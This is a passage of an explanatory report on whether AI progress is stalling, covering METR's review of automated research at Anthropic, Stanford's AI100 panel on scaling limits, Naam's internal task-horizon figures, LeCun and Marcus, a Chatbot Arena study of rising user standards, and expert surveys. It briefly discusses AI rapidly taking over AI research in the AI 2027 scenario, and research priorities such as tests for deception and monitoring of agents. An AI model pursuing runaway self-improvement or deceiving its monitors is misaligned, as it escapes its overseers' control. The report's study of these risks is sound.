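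METR's estimate concerns capability, so it does not show that Anthropic's models are becoming more reliable or safer twice as fast as before. Faster research could help with failures that can be tested for dependably, as Anthropic's automated researchers did in small models, but it could also leave testers less time with each new model. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low. But it thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

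### The limits described by Stanford's panel

Five days after METR's report, the 2026 panel of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) described scaling as close to its limits. AI100, based at Stanford University, asks a group of experts every five years to assess the state of the field. Michael Wooldridge of Oxford University chaired the 12-member panel, which included Peter Norvig, Toby Walsh and Sara Hooker.

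*Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the study's panel credits scaling, meaning ever more computing and data, with the main advances of the past five years. The panel believes developers are running short of new, high-quality data and that computing for the most advanced models costs too much. It expects the next phase to depend more on better algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning.

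The panel makes this argument only about larger training runs, not about capability in general. *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists the panel's twelve main conclusions, which include both the limits on scaling and an "unprecedented" pace of development. If that pace continues, the panel expects the next five years to be as surprising as the last five.

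METR found no evidence at Anthropic of a serious bottleneck in algorithms, training computing, computing for experiments or data that would prevent further progress within 12 months, which partly answers the panel even on data and computing. METR was not confident in this finding because its understanding changed several times as it learned more, and Anthropic redacted the analysis. The panel was also judging a longer period and the whole industry. A rich company may have enough data and chips for another year even if smaller companies, or the field over five years, do not.

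The panel adds that AI "is not yet paying its way", because its economic effects don't show up in national statistics or companies' returns. That could slow progress if investors lose patience, since improvement under a scaling law requires spending to keep multiplying. But economic returns don't measure what models can do. A business may gain little from a capable model because staff check everything it produces. The obstacle is then reliability or the organisation of work, and a larger model may not remove it.

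### Shorter horizons on real work

Ramez Naam, a technologist and novelist, uses data from inside AI companies to argue that benchmark trends exaggerate progress. In September 2026, OpenAI published its agents' monthly success rates from January to July on internal research tasks of different lengths. It extended the series in November with an updated method. Google DeepMind published a similar chart for a single period when it released Gemini 4 Argon.

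From these, Naam calculates that AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because he allowed for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Extrapolating from the Capabilities Index to METR's scale would give horizons of roughly six hours for Google, 41 times as long as his figure, and nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times as long. The original forecast in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly takes over AI research, is more than 100 times too high.

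Part of the gap comes from the way METR times its tasks. Its times are for a generally skilled programmer, and a specialist who knows the project can be up to ten times as fast. A nine-hour task on METR's scale could therefore take an OpenAI researcher as little as 54 minutes. If the full factor of ten applies, the 33-fold gap shrinks to about threefold, which is less than two doublings. Naam acknowledges the difference in timing but considers the remaining discrepancy important.

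He puts more weight on growth. Between June and October, OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon on internal work grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend would predict, so the gap was widening. This suggests that the benchmarks are increasingly measuring something other than real work, whereas a constant delay would only mean that real work follows the benchmarks some months later.

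Researchers may also give vaguer or harder work to an agent they trust more, so a 20-minute task in October may be harder than a 20-minute task in June. The horizon would then grow slowly even if the agent had improved a great deal. Benchmarks avoid this problem by keeping the tasks the same, but they leave out much of what makes real work hard. OpenAI could measure how much the mix of tasks matters by having its old and new models attempt the same sample of past requests, as it did when it compared the conduct of Sol and Astra on its staff's coding work.

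Naam's figures are more useful than the benchmark trend for deciding whether to leave an agent unsupervised, though they come from research at AI companies and other work may be easier. They also measure reliability more directly, because they show how often agents succeed at what people actually ask of them. Slow growth at 80 per cent success fits the Princeton team's finding that reliability has lagged behind capability.

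Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, expects very rapid progress by the standards of nearly any other technology, not a plateau. But he disputes that AI will soon improve itself in a runaway process. He estimates that the effect of better AI on further AI research would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Below that threshold, each improvement leads to a smaller one, so progress would depend on companies continuing to add money, people and chips. METR, by contrast, sees a significant risk that further gains will bring even faster acceleration. A doubled pace at Anthropic doesn't show which view is right, since AI can speed up research without making it self-sustaining.

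### LeCun and Marcus on the design of language models

Other sceptics base their doubts on how language models work. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, calls them "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, as the French magazine Alliancy reported in September 2026. He argues that text contains too little of what people and animals learn by watching and acting. A small child takes in an enormous amount of information through its eyes and, without being told, learns that unsupported objects fall. LeCun wants to build systems that plan using world models, which predict the consequences of actions in an abstract form.

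He has also argued that errors compound as a model writes, because each piece of text it generates may introduce an error it cannot recover from. This argument has the same weakness as the one about an agent's steps, since a model that reasons can notice a mistake and go back. If an agent could never recover from an error, it would need an error rate of about 7 per million pieces of text to succeed half the time on a task that requires writing 100,000 pieces. It is more likely that agents correct some of their errors.

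LeCun's point about physical understanding is harder to answer with present evidence, since most tests of language models involve text and code. But his claim is about human-level intelligence, and a language model could stop inventing court cases or issuing wrong refunds while remaining far from that level.

In his March 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that scaling laws are observations that may stop holding, unlike laws of nature, and that the measures that had improved with scale did not capture real comprehension. In his view, neural networks do well on material close to their training data and fail unpredictably on material further from it. He recommended combining them with explicit symbols, rules and stores of facts.

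The title's forecast about capability now looks wrong, because GPT-4 appeared a year later and the Capabilities Index has since risen by more than 40 points. His doubts about truthfulness have held up better, because models still hallucinate about obscure subjects, and the most accurate agent in the Princeton tests was also the worst at telling its successes from its failures.

Marcus also counts the search engines and programs that models now use as evidence for the combined systems he has long recommended. This is a fair explanation of why some errors became less common, and it matches the finding that search corrects faulty references. His view is also compatible with rapid progress, because customers will not see a plateau if developers overcome a real limit of neural networks by adding tools.

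### Why an unchanged model can seem to get worse

User complaints are another common source of the belief that progress has stopped. Some complaints are justified, because companies change the model behind a product name. But people may also judge the same answers more harshly once they have seen better ones. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, separated these explanations by studying judgements of models that did not change.

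They used records from Chatbot Arena, a public website where a visitor writes a prompt and receives answers from two anonymous models. The visitor votes for one answer, a tie or "both are bad", and sees the models' names only afterwards. The researchers kept 1,260,967 votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, in which both models were fixed versions, meaning either dated versions that the developer promised not to alter or models whose files were public.

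In their simplified model, a visitor votes "both are bad" when the better of the two answers falls below a personal standard:

max(quality of A, quality of B) < standard

If visitors' standards rise while the answers stay the same, more votes will be "both are bad". Visitors may still pick the same answer as the better one, because they can decide by comparing the two.

For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, compared with an average of 17.1 per cent. It rose in all 14 pairs that met often in both years, from 15.5 to 23.3 per cent overall. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. That share should have changed if visitors had become careless or one of the models had deteriorated unnoticed.

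A change in who was voting cannot explain the whole rise, because the share also rose by 1.90 points a month among the 24,508 voters tracked for at least a month. People who arrived in 2024 judged the same pair more severely on their first recorded vote than people who arrived in 2023. Having just seen a strong model did not affect a voter's next verdict, which suggests that standards rise gradually with experience.

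The combined effect could easily look like stagnation to anyone who tracked only dissatisfaction. Chen, Zheng and Zhu estimate that a typical model on the site in August 2024 would have beaten a typical one from May 2023 about 78 per cent of the time. Yet the share of "both are bad" votes was 19.4 per cent in May 2023 and 20.6 per cent in August 2024.

One limitation of the study is that it identifies voters by their internet address, which several people can share. The public records contain no prompts, only labels such as language, subject and difficulty, so visitors may have begun asking harder questions without the labels reflecting it. The data also don't show whether people demanded better answers or only became better at spotting flaws. The votes end in August 2024, so the rate may have changed since.

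The researchers' remedy is to keep some old, unchanged models in the comparison. If complaints about all of them rise, the cause must be the judges or the questions. When the researchers used other models to estimate each month's change in standards and subtracted it, the average upward trend fell from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. Companies could use the same method on the ratings they collect from customers.

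Rising standards can't explain the small gains in the Princeton study, because that study scored tasks against fixed answers or a correct final state. Rising standards better explain a general feeling that chatbots have stopped improving.

### What surveyed experts expect

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed 475 people for its *Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*, published in March 2025. About two thirds of them worked in universities. Of the respondents, 76 per cent thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. About 60 per cent did not believe that problems of factuality and trustworthiness would be solved soon.

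The first question is about reaching a distant goal in one way, so the answers aren't predictions that models will stop improving. Respondents may also have interpreted "current approaches" differently, since models trained to reason had been on sale for only a few months. The second question is more closely related to reliability, but "soon" could mean anything from one year to ten.

Part of the background to the second answer has already changed. The AAAI report noted that in late 2024 the best models answered fewer than half of SimpleQA questions correctly. Less than a year later, GPT-5-thinking with web search answered 95.1 per cent correctly. But the results on HalluHard show that the majority were right that the problem would outlast SimpleQA.

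In 2025, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published *Expert Survey: AI Reliability & Security Research Priorities*, in which 53 specialists rated 105 areas of research to identify where further work would do the most good. For importance, they judged whether solving an area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. For tractability, they judged whether up to $10 million of extra funding over two years would bring significant, measurable advances.

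Nearly every respondent found at least one area both important and tractable. The highest-ranked areas included the study of how new abilities emerge as models grow, tests of whether models help with weapons of mass destruction, tests for deception, and the monitoring of agents. The results suggest that specialists don't think this research has stalled. But people who choose to work on a problem are likely to believe the work is worthwhile, and with 53 people spread over 105 areas, each area has few well-informed ratings. The threshold for harm also lowers the ranking of everyday faults, such as a wrong answer about tax.

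The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and a group of superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction. In April and May 2026 it asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, defining AGI as a system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The experts' median probability that this would happen before 2100 was 80 per cent. Assuming it does, their median year was 2050, and the superforecasters' was 2047.

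These dates are compatible with rapid progress on most kinds of work, because a single occupation in which AI lags would delay them. They also don't show when an agent will be dependable enough for any particular job. The institute has warned that recent test results suggest the typical expert is substantially underestimating progress.

Earlier forecasts underestimated progress. In a tournament the institute ran in 2022, the median expert expected an AI system to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the median superforecaster in 2035. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so in July 2025. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration at Anthropic.

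Mowshowitz puts the doubled pace at Anthropic several months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*, but Naam finds that the task lengths in the same scenario are more than 100 times longer than AI can handle inside OpenAI and Google.
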